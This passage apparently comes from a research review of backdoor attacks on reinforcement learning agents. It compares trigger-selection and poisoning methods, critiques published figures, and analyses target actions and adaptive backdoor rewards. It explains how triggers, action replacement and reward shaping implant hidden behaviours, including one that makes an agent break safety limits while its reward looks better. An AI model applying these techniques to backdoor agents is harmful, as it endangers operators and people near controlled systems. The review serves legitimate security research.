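| Value | Acrobot | Bipedal Walker | Pendulum | Hopper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
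| Found by the search | 0.999 | 0.980 | 0.971 | 0.983 |
| Midpoint of the observed range | 0.879 | 0.708 | 0.904 | 0.733 |
| Median | 0.893 | 0.738 | 0.892 | 0.703 |
| Mean | 0.852 | 0.691 | 0.828 | 0.509 |
| Highest observed | 0.687 | 0.527 | 0.692 | 0.410 |
| Lowest observed | 0.679 | 0.514 | 0.704 | 0.427 |
| Random | 0.294 | 0.199 | 0.258 | 0.162 |

The search gave the best score in every task, beating the best alternative by about 0.07 in Pendulum and 0.25 in Hopper. The highest and lowest values come from a sample of states the agent visited, so this comparison doesn't cover impossible readings such as a CartPole velocity of 100.

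The order of the other rows is harder to explain. Values near the median occur more often in normal operation than values at either end, so a median trigger should interfere more with the agent's normal behaviour, according to the overlap estimate. But the median beat both extremes in all four tasks. The combined score doesn't show whether the extremes did worse on attack success or on normal performance.

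The scores for random values are suspiciously low. In Acrobot, both ends of the range score about 0.68 and the middle about 0.88, so we would expect a value in between to score about as well. The allowed range may be much wider than the observed one, so that many random values fall outside the observed range. Or Li and colleagues may have drawn a new random value for each poisoned transition, which would have left the agent no constant trigger to learn. Their description, "uniformly sampled from the valid range", could mean either one draw for the whole attack or a new draw each time. If they drew a new value each time, the last row shows only that a trigger has to stay the same.

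### What the noise test measured

Li and colleagues also tested the method under noise by adding a random number between $-\sigma$ and $\sigma$ to the candidate value at each step of the search. With $\sigma$ at 0.01, the combined score stayed between 0.96 and 0.98. At 0.05 it fell to between 0.83 and 0.86, and at 0.10 it was near or below 0.20 in several tasks. They conclude that an attack can still work when the trigger is delivered slightly imprecisely, up to a noise strength of about 0.05.

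The experiment does not support this conclusion well, because the noise disturbed the search and not the sensor. A noisy search finds a worse value, but the attacker can still use that value consistently in both the poisoning and the attack. Testing for imprecise delivery would require training an agent on one exact value and then showing it slightly different ones.

The size of the noise is also hard to interpret because the variables have different ranges. A noise strength of 0.05 is 2.5% of the range of a cosine (−1 to 1), but less than 0.1% of the range of the speed of Acrobot's second link (−28.27 to 28.27), unless Li and colleagues rescaled the variables first. The collapse at 0.10 is odd too. The search normally starts from the middle of the allowed range, and midpoint values scored 0.71 to 0.90 in the value comparison, so a noisy search apparently did worse than no search.

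### Would the trigger work on a clean agent?

The search runs before the agent is poisoned, so it looks for a value that already pushes the clean policy towards the target action. Some of the attack's later success may come from this existing tendency rather than from the backdoor.

In CartPole with "push right" as the target action, for example, the search could select an angle reading that shows the pole leaning right. A clean agent that received this reading at every step would push right much of the time and soon drop the pole, even though it has no backdoor.

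*Stop-and-Go* (2020), a study of backdoors in traffic control, distinguishes backdoors from adversarial perturbations, which are input changes that mislead an unaltered network. Li and colleagues call their own search "adversarial input synthesis", so they use an adversarial perturbation to build a backdoor.

A researcher can separate the two effects by showing the same trigger to a clean agent, as Kiourti and colleagues did in *TrojDRL*. *TooBadRL* compares its attack with five others and with other choices of variable and value, but it does not test the chosen trigger on a clean agent.

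If a backdoored agent takes the target action 95% of the time when the trigger is present, its published attack success rate would be 0.95, regardless of how often a clean agent does the same. Poisoning has added 62 percentage points if the clean agent's rate is 33%, but only 5 if it is 90%.

The same uncertainty affects normal performance. If a clean agent would usually take the target action when the trigger condition arises, the overlap estimate gives a small loss of normal performance, even for a trigger that arises often. The search tends to select such values. In the comparison of variables, the optimised triggers left normal performance at 1.000 in Acrobot, Pendulum and Hopper. This could mean that the backdoor was well hidden or that it changed very little.

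The concern is probably more serious in Acrobot and Pendulum than in Hopper and Bipedal Walker. Acrobot has three actions and Pendulum has a single torque, so changing one input could easily make a clean policy output the target action. Hopper has three driven joints and Bipedal Walker has four. A search over one number can hardly make a clean policy produce an arbitrary combination of three or four torques, so most of the success in these two tasks probably comes from the poisoning.

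A good starting value could still help there by making the backdoor easier to learn. In *TooBadRL*, the agent receives the backdoor reward only when its action is close enough to the target. If the trigger already moves the policy near the target, the agent will earn that reward more often while exploring. This would also explain why influential variables score better. But they would also score better if the trigger already worked on clean agents, so the link between influence and combined score does not establish which explanation is right.

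Two clean agents would be useful as controls. One, a copy saved at the moment of the search, would show how strong the original push was. The other, a copy trained to the end without poisoning, would show whether that push lasts through further training.

Checking the training data or retraining the agent can remove an implanted backdoor, but neither would help if a clean agent responds to the trigger in the same way. In that case, the agent's owner has to protect the sensors or train a policy that relies less on a single reading.

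### Errors in the published figures

The third version of *TooBadRL* reports several numbers that contradict each other. Its main comparison covers nine tasks and three common training algorithms (PPO, TRPO and A2C) and averages ten runs. The later experiments on variables and values use only PPO and average five runs. With PPO on the same four tasks, the same method always scores higher in the later experiments.

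| Task | Main comparison | Later experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Acrobot | 0.946 | 0.999 |
| Bipedal Walker | 0.917 | 0.980 |
| Pendulum | 0.914 | 0.971 |
| Hopper | 0.970 | 0.983 |

If the five runs were among the ten, the other five in Acrobot must have averaged about 0.89. Runs would then differ so much that an average of five is a weak basis for comparing methods. In lecture slides on evaluating reinforcement learning (*L18 2024fa Evaluation*), Wu (2024) makes the general point that five runs are too few to show which of several methods is better. Wu adds that the reported numbers tend to overestimate the true average.

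This matters little for a gap as large as the one between 0.98 and 0.16 in Hopper, but the gaps in the main comparison are much smaller. Li and colleagues report the highest combined score for their method in all nine tasks, but its lead is only 0.002 in Pendulum, 0.003 in Lunar Lander and 0.005 in Half Cheetah. With PPO alone, another method scores higher in four of the nine tasks.

One of the errors changes a stated result. The three attack success rates of *TooBadRL* on Half Cheetah are 0.894, 0.764 and 0.538, which average 0.732, but the printed average is 0.829. Li and colleagues cite the printed figure when they list the tasks in which their method had the highest success rate, although TrojDRL's average of 0.752 is higher than the correct figure. In the same row, the averages for another competing method are in the wrong columns.

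Some combined scores in *TooBadRL* are impossible. The harmonic mean of two numbers always lies between them, but one competing attack in Pendulum has a normal performance of 0.809, an attack success rate of 0.820 and a combined score of 0.854. Averaging the scores of separate runs cannot explain this, because it can lower the result, as in *UNIDOOR*, but never raise it. Eight of the 27 combined scores for TooBadRL's own attack are also higher than the harmonic mean of their components. In Hopper with PPO, for example, components of 0.941 and 0.983 allow at most 0.961, but the printed score is 0.970.

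These errors make the third decimal places meaningless, but they are small compared with the main differences in the value comparison and don't show that the method fails. Anyone who wants to cite the figures should check whether a later version corrects them.

### Placing the trigger where the policy is insensitive

SpecDRL, introduced in *Toward Subspace-Perturbed Trajectory-Aware Backdoor Attacks in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (ICML 2026), appears to follow the opposite principle. It places triggers in the parts of the input to which the policy is least sensitive. It also poisons the most influential time steps and adjusts the false rewards so that the agent's estimates of future reward stay consistent.

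A subspace here is a set of directions in which an input can change. For a small change $\delta$ to a state $s$,

$$\pi(a \mid s + \delta) \approx \pi(a \mid s) + \nabla_s \pi(a \mid s) \cdot \delta .$$

The policy is insensitive to $\delta$ when the last term is close to zero. An Atari agent receives thousands of pixel values, and many combinations of small changes to them barely affect which action it chooses. A CartPole agent receives only four numbers and needs most of them, so an attacker has far fewer such combinations to choose from.

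Normal play depends little on an insensitive direction, so teaching the network to respond to it should reduce performance on the ordinary task less. A clean agent will also mostly ignore the trigger, which meets the condition that Kiourti and colleagues set in *TrojDRL*. A high success rate is therefore better evidence of an implanted backdoor than it would be with a trigger chosen by *TooBadRL*. The disadvantage for the attacker is that the poisoning has to create the whole response.

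*Planning Stealthy Backdoor Attacks in MDPs with Observation-Based Triggers* (2025) describes earlier attacks that also rely on a region that normal operation does not use. The backdoored policy differs from the original only in states that the original policy never visits, and a false observation takes the agent there. Those states are unfamiliar to the agent, whereas a direction that SpecDRL uses may vary all the time without affecting what the agent does.

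In experiments on 12 Atari games, SpecDRL achieved an attack success rate near 100%, implanted the backdoor faster and preserved normal performance. These results come from the full method, which also selects time steps and adjusts rewards, so they show that a trigger in an insensitive part of the input can be reliable, but not that its placement makes it reliable.

### Fitting the trigger to the agent's learning

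In an earlier approach, Cui, Han and colleagues (2024), in *BadRL*, wanted to poison as little as possible. They chose both the moments to attack and the form of the trigger with this in mind. For the moments, they defined the attack value of a state as the loss the agent would suffer by taking the target action there:

$$V_A(s) = Q^{*}(s, \pi^{*}(s)) - Q^{*}(s, a^{\dagger}),$$

where $\pi^{*}(s)$ is the best action and $Q^{*}$ the return to expect if the agent plays perfectly afterwards. In Breakout, moving the wrong way matters little while the ball is far from the paddle and a great deal just before it arrives. The attacker estimates these values in a simulator and poisons only the states that rank near the top of those seen so far.

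Each training example has a gradient, the direction in which it pushes the network's parameters. If the gradients of clean and poisoned examples are unrelated, ordinary training can gradually erase the backdoor. Cui and colleagues therefore tuned the trigger itself to maximise the mutual information between the two sets of gradients, a measure of how much can be learned about one set from the other. They wanted ordinary training to help maintain the backdoor.

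The algorithm printed in *BadRL* adds the same pattern to every state it selects, although the abstract describes a distinct trigger for each targeted state. It may be more accurate to describe the trigger as fitted to the targeted states as a group.

Cui and colleagues compared the method with TrojDRL and with a variant, BadRL-CE, which tunes the trigger to make the current policy choose the target action. The search in *TooBadRL* has the same aim. They poisoned 0.003% of training steps in Pong and Breakout and 0.002% in Qbert and Space Invaders.

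| Game | Attack success: BadRL | BadRL-CE | TrojDRL | Loss of score under attack: BadRL | BadRL-CE | TrojDRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 100% | 100% | 99% | 100% | 59% | 88% |
| Breakout | 100% | 0.4% | 27% | 85% | 20% | 3% |
| Qbert | 100% | 100% | 35% | 76% | 58% | 5% |
| Space Invaders | 100% | 90% | 16% | 76% | 50% | 33% |

In Breakout, the attacker showed BadRL's trigger in only 0.47% of the states the agent met during testing, and the agent still lost 85% of its score. TrojDRL did far better in its original tests than in the comparison with BadRL, but in those tests Kiourti and colleagues poisoned about eight times as large a share of the training states as BadRL did in Breakout. The comparison presumably limited TrojDRL to BadRL's smaller share. If so, the table shows that TrojDRL does badly with very little poisoning, not that it is worse in general.

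Cui and colleagues also prove that a suitable backdoored policy exists if a triggered state can never arise naturally. Under this assumption, no state has to satisfy both aims of the attack. The assumption holds for a white patch on a game screen, but it can fail for a trigger from *TooBadRL*, whose search may return a value that occurs in normal operation.

Later researchers have kept BadRL's rule for when the trigger appears more than its tuned trigger. *ORAN-DEFEND* (2026), a study of defences for agents that manage mobile networks, includes BadRL among its test attacks. These attacks differ in when the trigger appears and how the attacker alters the rewards, so the study tests BadRL's timing rule without the tuned trigger.

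### Do the prescriptions conflict?

*TooBadRL* and *BadRL* seem to disagree about tuning a trigger against the current policy. *TooBadRL* got its best results that way, while *BadRL* reports that BadRL-CE, its variant that does this, fails to produce effective attacks. But in *BadRL*'s own table, the variant has success rates of 100% in Pong and Qbert and 90% in Space Invaders, and it fails completely only in Breakout. It did less damage than the main BadRL attack in every game, however.

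Cui and colleagues argue that this kind of tuning assumes a fixed policy, whereas a policy in training changes at every step, so a trigger that misleads the current policy may have no effect on a later one. Their explanation doesn't rule out the method of Li and colleagues, who come close to meeting the assumption by waiting until the agent's score has levelled off before they search. Repeating the search up to 100 times during the poisoning phase raised the combined score by no more than 0.002.

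*TooBadRL* compared its method with BadRL and found that BadRL interfered less with the agents' normal performance but was less reliable in the robot tasks. In Hopper, BadRL had a normal performance of 0.865 and an attack success rate of 0.544, against 0.850 and 0.786 for *TooBadRL*. Cui and colleagues designed BadRL for images, which have many pixels to tune, and for very small amounts of poisoning. Its weaker results on a short list of sensor readings do not show how the two methods would compare in the Atari games.

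*TooBadRL* and SpecDRL disagree partly because they consider different quantities. The influence score measures how much the policy's output changes when a variable moves from its average to its actual value, which can be a large change. A policy may respond strongly to that change and still not respond to small ones. For example, a CartPole agent may be almost certain to push right when the pole leans 5 degrees to the right. A reading of 6 degrees would not change the push, but a reading of 5 degrees to the left would reverse it. The angle is then influential, even though the policy is insensitive to small changes in it at that moment.

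The evidence conflicts on whether triggers can reliably use variables that the policy ignores at any value. In *TooBadRL*, triggers on variables with little influence sometimes scored below 0.2, which suggests avoiding them. SpecDRL's success suggests that a network can learn to respond to input it previously ignored. The difference may come from the inputs, because an image has thousands of pixels that can together form a distinctive pattern, while a single unimportant sensor reading does not. It may also come from the training, since SpecDRL concentrates its poisoning on influential time steps. And if *TooBadRL* succeeds partly because its triggers already work on clean agents, triggers on unimportant variables may score low partly because they lack that advantage. Testing triggers on the most and least influential variables of the same agents, with equal poisoning and clean agents for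 comparison, would separate these explanations.

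## Which target actions are easy to implant, and which do damage?

A high attack success rate can mean that the agent would have taken the target action anyway. An agent that picks at random takes any given target action 50% of the time in CartPole, which has two actions; 33% in Acrobot, which has three (a torque of −1, 0 or 1); and 25% in Lunar Lander, which has four (fire the left, right or main engine, or do nothing).

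A trained agent does not pick at random, but these figures still apply to the averages in *UNIDOOR*, because Ma and colleagues use every action equally often as a target in these three tasks. In Acrobot, for example, each torque is the target of two of the six single triggers. Suppose an agent ignores the triggers and applies the three torques in shares $p_1$, $p_2$ and $p_3$. Its average success rate is then

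$$\frac{2p_1 + 2p_2 + 2p_3}{6} = \frac{1}{3},$$

whatever its preferences.

Ma and colleagues used the same triggers to test several reward rules from earlier attacks. In Acrobot, the rule from BadRL had an average success rate of 0.331, almost exactly what an agent without a backdoor would reach by ignoring the triggers. Its combined score was still 0.459. An agent with perfect normal performance and no backdoor could get a combined score of 0.67 in CartPole, 0.50 in Acrobot and 0.40 in Lunar Lander.

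A simple correction subtracts the chance level $b$ and rescales the result, so that 0 means no better than chance and 1 means complete success:

$$\text{adjusted rate} = \frac{\text{attack success rate} - b}{1 - b}.$$

The table applies it to TrojDRL's fixed reward of plus or minus 1 and to the adaptive reward in *UNIDOOR*. The adjusted figures are calculated from the published ones.

| Task | Chance level | Fixed reward: published | Fixed reward: adjusted | Adaptive reward: published | Adaptive reward: adjusted |
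|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 0.50 | 0.980 | 0.96 | 0.981 | 0.96 |
| Acrobot | 0.33 | 0.547 | 0.32 | 0.885 | 0.83 |
| Lunar Lander | 0.25 | 0.410 | 0.21 | 0.913 | 0.88 |

The correction assumes that a clean agent ignores the triggers. But each trigger overwrites a reading that the agent may normally use, and a clean agent may take the target action in response to the false reading.

### Targets that match the normal response

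One CartPole trigger in *UNIDOOR* sets the pole's angle to −0.42, which means the pole leans left, and its target action is "push left". A clean agent would probably push left too, because the cart has to move back under the pole to balance it. Another trigger sets the pole's angular velocity to −100, as if the pole were falling left very fast, and has the same target action.

This is an inference from the physics of the task, since Ma and colleagues do not report how clean agents respond to their triggers. Both readings lie far outside what the agent sees in training, so its response is uncertain. But a network that has learned to push left when the pole falls left will probably do the same for an extreme reading.

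The other two triggers, a position at the far left and a high speed to the right, both have "push right" as their target action and are harder to judge. A cart at the far left needs to move right, but pushing it right straight away tips the pole left. A good controller first pushes left briefly so that the pole tips right, then pushes right to follow it. A clean agent could therefore push either way in response to a false position reading, depending on the other readings.

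If a clean agent always pushes left for the first two triggers and pushes right half the time for the other two, its average success rate is 0.75 without any poisoning. In CartPole, the five reward rules that Ma and colleagues compared had success rates between 0.82 and 1.00. These rates are weak evidence that the backdoors work, and they hardly help to compare the rules. A better test would pair a left-leaning pole with the target action "push right", because a clean agent should almost never push right when the pole leans left.

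MountainCar may have the same problem. The car climbs the hill by building up speed, so a good policy accelerates in the direction the car is already moving. One trigger sets the observed speed to the highest possible value to the right, and its target action is "accelerate to the right". The other trigger's target action is "do not accelerate", which a good policy would rarely choose. With the adaptive reward, the average success rate over the two triggers was 0.726. If the first trigger's rate was close to 1, the second's was only about 0.45.

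### Why harmful actions can be hard to teach

An agent learns to prefer actions that lead to high returns, so an attacker has to make up for whatever the target action costs the agent later. Rathbun, Oprea and Amato (2024), in *Adversarial Inception Backdoor Attacks against Reinforcement Learning*, illustrate this with a very small task. In the first state, the target action ends the episode with no reward. The other action leads to a reward of 1 at every later step, which makes it worth

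$$\gamma + \gamma^2 + \gamma^3 + \dots = \frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}.$$

If rewards in this task can't exceed 1, an attacker can reward the target action with at most 1. That is too little to make the agent prefer it whenever $\gamma$ is above one half. At a typical $\gamma$ of 0.99, the other action has a value of 99.

An attacker can't always rely on larger false rewards to implant a target action, because many training programs cut rewards off at fixed limits and a reward outside the task's normal range is easy to detect. Rathbun and colleagues therefore compared their own attack, Q-Incept, with SleeperNets and TrojDRL while keeping all false rewards inside the normal range.

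| Task | Target action | Q-Incept | SleeperNets | TrojDRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | Do nothing | 100% | 100% | 99.3% |
| Safety Car (driving a robot car) | Accelerate | 100% | 87.0% | 54.0% |
| Pacman | Do nothing | 100% | 11.3% | 13.5% |
| Frogger | Move down | 100% | 0% | 4.4% |
| CAGE-2 (defending a computer network) | Do nothing | 93.2% | 0.1% | 5.6% |
| Highway Merge (simplified driving) | Merge right | 61.6% | 1.5% | 1.2% |

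Rathbun and colleagues suggest that the target action is easy to implant in Breakout because the player can often stand still for several steps without losing anything. In Frogger, moving down at the wrong time can end the game. In Highway Merge, merging right can cause a crash, which ends the episode and all further rewards. Rewards there are never negative, so the attacker also cannot punish the agent for ignoring the target action.

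SleeperNets succeeded 100%, 11.3% and 0.1% of the time in the three tasks where the target action was "do nothing". An action that is easy to implant in one task can therefore be hard to implant in another. How much the action hurts the agent's performance in each task may explain the difference, but the tasks also differ in their rewards, number of actions and share of poisoned data. One result in Frogger also doesn't fit this explanation. With only a third as much poisoning, SleeperNets and TrojDRL succeeded about 45% of the time, far more often than in the table. Trying several target actions in the same game would test the explanation more directly.

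TrojDRL can force an agent to take the target action more often during training, but this doesn't make the action more valuable, because the agent learns from the bad consequences. In Q-Incept, the attacker instead edits the record after the episode. The attacker finds steps where the agent took a good action, adds the trigger to the recorded state and replaces the recorded action with the target, so that the target action appears to have produced the good action's outcome.

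In CAGE-2, the success rate stayed below 5% when Rathbun and colleagues left out this replacement. The replacement therefore matters even with a fixed list of actions, if the target action is harmful. With it, the agent learns that the target action is safe in triggered states, although the action is just as harmful there as anywhere else.

### Why continuous actions are harder

When actions are continuous, the agent may never produce the target action. Suppose an agent draws each joint's torque uniformly at random from the range −1 to 1, and the attacker counts an action as a success if it lies within 0.05 of the target. With one joint and a target at least 0.05 from either end of the range, the accepted values span a length of 0.1 out of 2, so the chance of success is 5%.

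With six joints, as in Half Cheetah, *UNIDOOR* measures the straight-line distance between the two lists of six torques. The accepted actions form a six-dimensional ball with a radius of 0.05, and the possible actions form a cube with sides of length 2. The chance of success is the ratio of their volumes:

$$\frac{\tfrac{\pi^3}{6} \times 0.05^6}{2^6} \approx 1.3 \times 10^{-9}.$$

The agent would need nearly 800 million steps on average to hit the target once. If each joint only has to be within 0.05 of its target value, the chance is $0.05^6$, or about 16 in a billion. That is twelve times as high, but still far too low to be practical.

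Real policies don't spread their actions evenly across their range, so these numbers only illustrate how quickly the difficulty grows with the number of joints. *Fox in the Henhouse* (2025), a study of backdoors from outside suppliers, also accepts any action within a tolerance, on the grounds that forcing exact values is difficult and unnecessary. Its attack worked about as well with five-dimensional actions as in games with a fixed list of actions.

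An attacker can give the agent examples of the target action by replacing the recorded action in some of the poisoned transitions, so the agent doesn't have to find it by chance. Ma and colleagues add a little random noise to the replacement action, so the agent sees several slightly different versions of it.

They tested how much the replacement matters by removing it and leaving the rest of the attack unchanged.

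| Group of tasks | Combined score with replacement | Combined score without | Attack success with replacement | Attack success without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gym (CartPole and five others) | 0.895 | 0.870 | 0.855 | 0.843 |
| PyBullet (simulated robots) | 0.872 | 0.450 | 0.888 | 0.421 |
| Multi-agent tasks | 0.589 | 0.104 | 0.533 | 0.095 |

In the multi-agent tasks, the combined score fell by 82%. The small drop in Gym fits the explanation, because four of its six tasks have a fixed list of actions and a fifth, Pendulum, is controlled by a single torque.

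The success rate of 0.421 in PyBullet is far higher than expected from the calculation for random torques. The PyBullet agents must have come close to the target often enough to learn it without help. One reason may be that the target action for every robot trigger in this group is a torque of 1 or −1 on all joints, which is at the end of the range.

### Targets at the end of the range

In *TrojanTO*, Dai, Ma and colleagues (2025) directly tested how much the choice of target action matters. Their agents learn from a fixed set of recorded episodes and predict the next action from a sequence of past states and actions, much as a language model predicts the next word. The attacker alters the agent after training. An attack succeeds if every joint is within a tolerance of its target value at a single triggered step.

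| Target action | Hopper | Half Cheetah | Walker |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 on every joint | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.993 |
| −1 on every joint | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| 0 on every joint | 0.513 | 0.777 | 0.110 |
| Fixed random values | 0.413 | 0.420 | 0.243 |

Two other targets, each with different values for different joints, had success rates between 0.16 and 0.51. The number of joints doesn't explain the pattern by itself, since a target of 0 on every joint was easier to implant in Half Cheetah, which has six joints, than in Hopper, which has three.

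One likely reason the extreme targets succeed is that many control networks end with a function such as tanh, which squeezes any number into the range from −1 to 1. The multi-agent policies in *UNIDOOR* work this way. Any raw output above about 1.8 produces a torque within 0.05 of 1, whereas only raw outputs between about −0.05 and 0.05 produce a torque within 0.05 of 0. The attacker therefore has to control the raw output more precisely to implant a moderate target.

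The training method may also matter. Dai and colleagues found that changing the rewards made almost no difference to their attack, because their agents copy recorded actions instead of learning by trial and error. Their figures therefore don't apply directly to the agents in *UNIDOOR*. But *UNIDOOR* uses extreme targets for all its single-agent tasks with continuous actions, including maximum torque in Pendulum and maximum motor speed in Bipedal Walker. Its success rates in these tasks probably overstate how well an attacker could force a moderate action, such as a slight turn.

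A wider tolerance doesn't necessarily make the attack easier. When Ma and colleagues widened it within a small range, the results did not steadily improve. In their attack, the tolerance also determines which actions earn the backdoor reward during training, and they suggest that widening it may make the link between trigger and target less clear.

### What happens when the trigger stays on

A success rate measures how often the agent takes the target action, not whether the action does harm. To measure harm, Ma and colleagues kept the trigger active throughout each episode in six tasks. The last three rows of the table give scores for Pendulum and Bipedal Walker, and the number of steps needed to reach the goal for MountainCar.

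| Task | Forced action | Trigger off | Trigger on | Compared with a random policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | Push left, or push right | Balances for 495 steps | 10.0 or 10.7 steps | Worse |
| Acrobot | No torque | Finishes in 114 steps | Never finishes within 500 | About the same (495 steps) |
| Lunar Lander | Fire main engine | Score of 238 | Score of −859 | Far worse |
| MountainCar | Accelerate right | 127 | Never finishes within 10,000 | Worse (7,291) |
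| Pendulum | Maximum torque left, or right | −160 | −1,370 or −1,235 | About the same (−1,377) |
| Bipedal Walker | Maximum motor speed, either direction | 217 | −117 or −112 | About the same |

The agent failed in all six tasks, but these results depend as much on the tasks as on the backdoors. Any CartPole controller that always pushes in the same direction soon drops the pole, whether the cause is a backdoor or a jammed motor. The backdoor lets an attacker choose when this happens.

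The comparison also lacks a clean agent that receives the same false reading, so some of the damage may come from the reading rather than the backdoor.

The harm an action does can depend heavily on how long the agent repeats it. Acrobot fails if the motor never applies torque, because the chain hangs still, but a single step without torque would probably delay the swing only slightly. In Lunar Lander, a soft landing requires the main engine, but firing it continuously ruins the flight.

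### Why the moment matters

One wrong push in CartPole usually does little. With the task's standard constants, a single push on a cart with an upright, motionless pole changes the pole's turning speed by about 0.29 radians per second. At that speed, the pole turns about a third of a degree in one time step of 0.02 seconds. The agent can cancel the motion with its next push, long before the pole reaches the 12 degrees at which the episode ends.

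The same wrong push that is harmless in the first case ends the episode when the pole already leans 10 degrees to the right and is falling further right at 0.6 radians per second. If the agent keeps pushing right, the pole stops at about 11.3 degrees and comes back up. If the first push goes left, the pole passes 12 degrees two steps later and the episode ends, even though both of the following pushes are correct.

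A well-trained agent rarely lets the pole lean that far, so an attacker who can force only one push may have to wait a long time for the right moment. *BadRL*'s attack value is one way to find such moments.

Dai and colleagues argue that an attacker could cause an irreversible disaster by controlling one action at a critical moment. This is plausible for a car next to oncoming traffic or a drone close to a wall. But their success rate doesn't test this claim, because it measures only whether the agent took the target action at one triggered step, not what happened to the robot afterwards.

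In another backdoor, a single triggered observation makes the agent repeat the target action for another 5, 10 or 15 steps. The combined score stayed between 0.85 and 0.97 in three robot tasks. The effect ends when the triggered observation drops out of the agent's memory, which covers fewer than 20 steps. The only target action used in these tests was a torque of 1 on every joint, which had been one of the easiest to implant.

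### Damage that the agent's score does not show

In all of these tests, damage means a lower score. Some agents are also measured separately on safety. For example, a delivery robot could earn rewards for reaching its destination and incur a cost each time it enters a dangerous area. Its owner wants it to earn as much reward as possible while keeping the total cost below a limit.

Guo, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *PNAct*, designed a backdoor that makes an agent exceed its cost limit without reducing its reward. They tested it in three simulated tasks in which a car, a point-shaped robot or a four-legged "ant" must reach a goal while avoiding eight hazards. The area also contains five vases, normally placed at random, and an attacker could create the trigger by moving them into a cross.

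No single action would be unsafe in every state, so the attack has no fixed target action and is closer to what this report calls a policy-level backdoor. Guo and colleagues first train two ordinary agents for each task, an unsafe one that ignores the cost and a safe one that takes it into account. Then, during backdoor training, both agents propose an action in every state. If the trigger is present, the unsafe agent's action is the wanted one ($a^+$) and the safe agent's is the unwanted one ($a^-$). Without the trigger, the roles are reversed.

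The backdoored agent learns to move towards the wanted action and away from the unwanted one. For continuous actions, training minimises

$$\lambda \lVert \pi(s) - a^+ \rVert^2 - (1-\lambda)\lVert \pi(s) - a^- \rVert^2,$$

where $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two. If $\lambda$ is above one half, we can find the best action by setting the derivative to zero:

$$\pi(s) = a^+ + \frac{1-\lambda}{2\lambda-1}\,(a^+ - a^-).$$

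The agent overshoots the wanted action, moving farther from the unwanted one. With a $\lambda$ of 0.8, it overshoots by a third of the distance between the two actions. If the limits on its actions allow, the agent would therefore be more cautious than the safe agent when the trigger is absent and more reckless than the unsafe agent when it is present.

Guo and colleagues set the cost limit at 25. They combined three methods of training the safe agent with five intervals between triggered episodes, which gives 45 settings across the three tasks. The table shows five of them, with averages over 100 episodes.

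| Task, method for the safe agent, interval | Reward, no trigger | Cost, no trigger | Reward, trigger | Cost, trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car, RCPO, 5 | 16.85 | 16.66 | 26.56 | 46.80 |
| Point, TRPO-Lag, 5 | 21.04 | 22.90 | 24.33 | 55.20 |
| Ant, TRPO-Lag, 5 | 32.72 | 22.70 | 54.01 | 41.70 |
| Point, PPO-Lag, 20 | 8.53 | 24.99 | 11.31 | 25.78 |
| Point, PPO-Lag, 25 | 9.07 | 20.03 | 6.85 | 20.86 |

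In the first three rows, the trigger roughly doubles or triples the cost. It also raises the reward, because the agent can now take the shortest route through a hazard. An operator who watched only the reward would think the agent was doing better than usual.

Guo and colleagues call an attack effective if the trigger raises the average cost to more than 25. They call it stealthy if the cost without the trigger is no higher than 25 and the trigger doesn't lower the reward. By their count, 40 of the 45 settings meet both conditions. All five failures occurred with the two longest intervals, when the agent saw the trigger least often.

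These yes-or-no conditions hide large differences in strength. The fourth row counts as a full success, although the trigger raised the average cost by less than 1. Individual episode costs in that row have a spread of about 30. If this is a standard deviation, each average is uncertain by about 3, so the trigger may have had no effect.

The stronger results are convincing, partly because Guo and colleagues also showed the trigger to clean agents. The average cost of the nine safe agents changed by at most 3.2, so the arrangement of the vases isn't dangerous in itself. But in the second row of the table, the trigger raised the cost by more than 32, to about the level of the clean agent that ignored safety.

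Four of the nine safe agents exceeded the cost limit even without a trigger, while backdoored agents trained on their actions mostly stayed below it. With PPO-Lag in the car task, for instance, the safe agent's average cost was 32.16, and the backdoored agents had costs between 19 and 25. Guo and colleagues suggest that the unwanted actions may be responsible for the improvement, which would fit the formula above. Their main experiments don't include an agent trained on the wanted actions alone, so the improvement could also come from another part of the training.

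## Why does a more reliable trigger often cost normal performance?

A backdoored agent uses the same network to learn both its normal task and the backdoor from rewards. An attacker can raise the backdoor reward to make the trigger more reliable, but this also gives the backdoor more influence over the network. Ma and colleagues call the result a distraction dilemma, in which one task dominates training. They expect the backdoor to dominate early because it is simpler. The agent only has to connect one trigger with one action, while its normal task requires a good decision in every state.

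### How a large reward crowds out the task

The algorithms in most of these experiments change the network after each batch of transitions, and the advantage of an action sets the size of its effect. If a share $\beta$ of the batch is poisoned, the change to the network's parameters $\theta$ is roughly

$$\Delta\theta \;\propto\; (1-\beta)\,\mathbb{E}\bigl[A\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi(a \mid s)\bigr] + \beta\,\mathbb{E}\bigl[A^{\dagger}\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi(a \mid \mathcal{F}_s(s,\delta))\bigr],$$

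where $A$ is the advantage in a normal transition and $A^{\dagger}$ the advantage in a poisoned one. The second advantage grows with the backdoor reward. If the attacker poisons 1% of the transitions and their advantages are about 100 times as large as the normal ones, the backdoor affects the network as much as the whole of the task.

PPO, the most common algorithm in this research, can make the problem worse because many versions rescale the advantages in each batch to a standard deviation of 1. Suppose 99 normal transitions have advantages with a standard deviation of 1, and a single poisoned transition has an advantage of 50. The batch's standard deviation is then about 5, so rescaling shrinks the normal advantages to about a fifth of their size, and the agent still learns its task but more slowly.

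TrojDRL's rule gives a fixed reward for the target action and an equal penalty for any other. Ma and colleagues varied this amount for 38 backdoor designs in six tasks, including CartPole, Lunar Lander and Bipedal Walker. Larger rewards tended to raise the attack success rate and lower normal performance. No single value worked for all the designs, and a value that worked for one could fail completely for another.

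This is unsurprising because the tasks use different reward scales. CartPole gives 1 per step, MountainCar subtracts 1 per step until the car reaches the goal, and Lunar Lander adds or subtracts 100 at the end of a flight. A backdoor reward of 1 therefore equals the normal reward for a step in CartPole but is only a hundredth of the reward for a safe landing in Lunar Lander.

### An adaptive backdoor reward

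Ma and colleagues therefore let the backdoor reward change during training. The attacker estimates normal performance and attack success from the agent's stored experience and compares both estimates with a rough forecast of how they should rise.

At first, the attacker can only raise the backdoor reward, and does so when the agent is learning its task as expected but the backdoor is lagging behind. Once the attack success rate has levelled off, the attacker narrows the range of possible rewards. The current reward becomes the new upper limit if normal performance is too low and still falling, or the new lower limit if attack success is too low and falling. Each time, the next reward is the midpoint of the remaining range.

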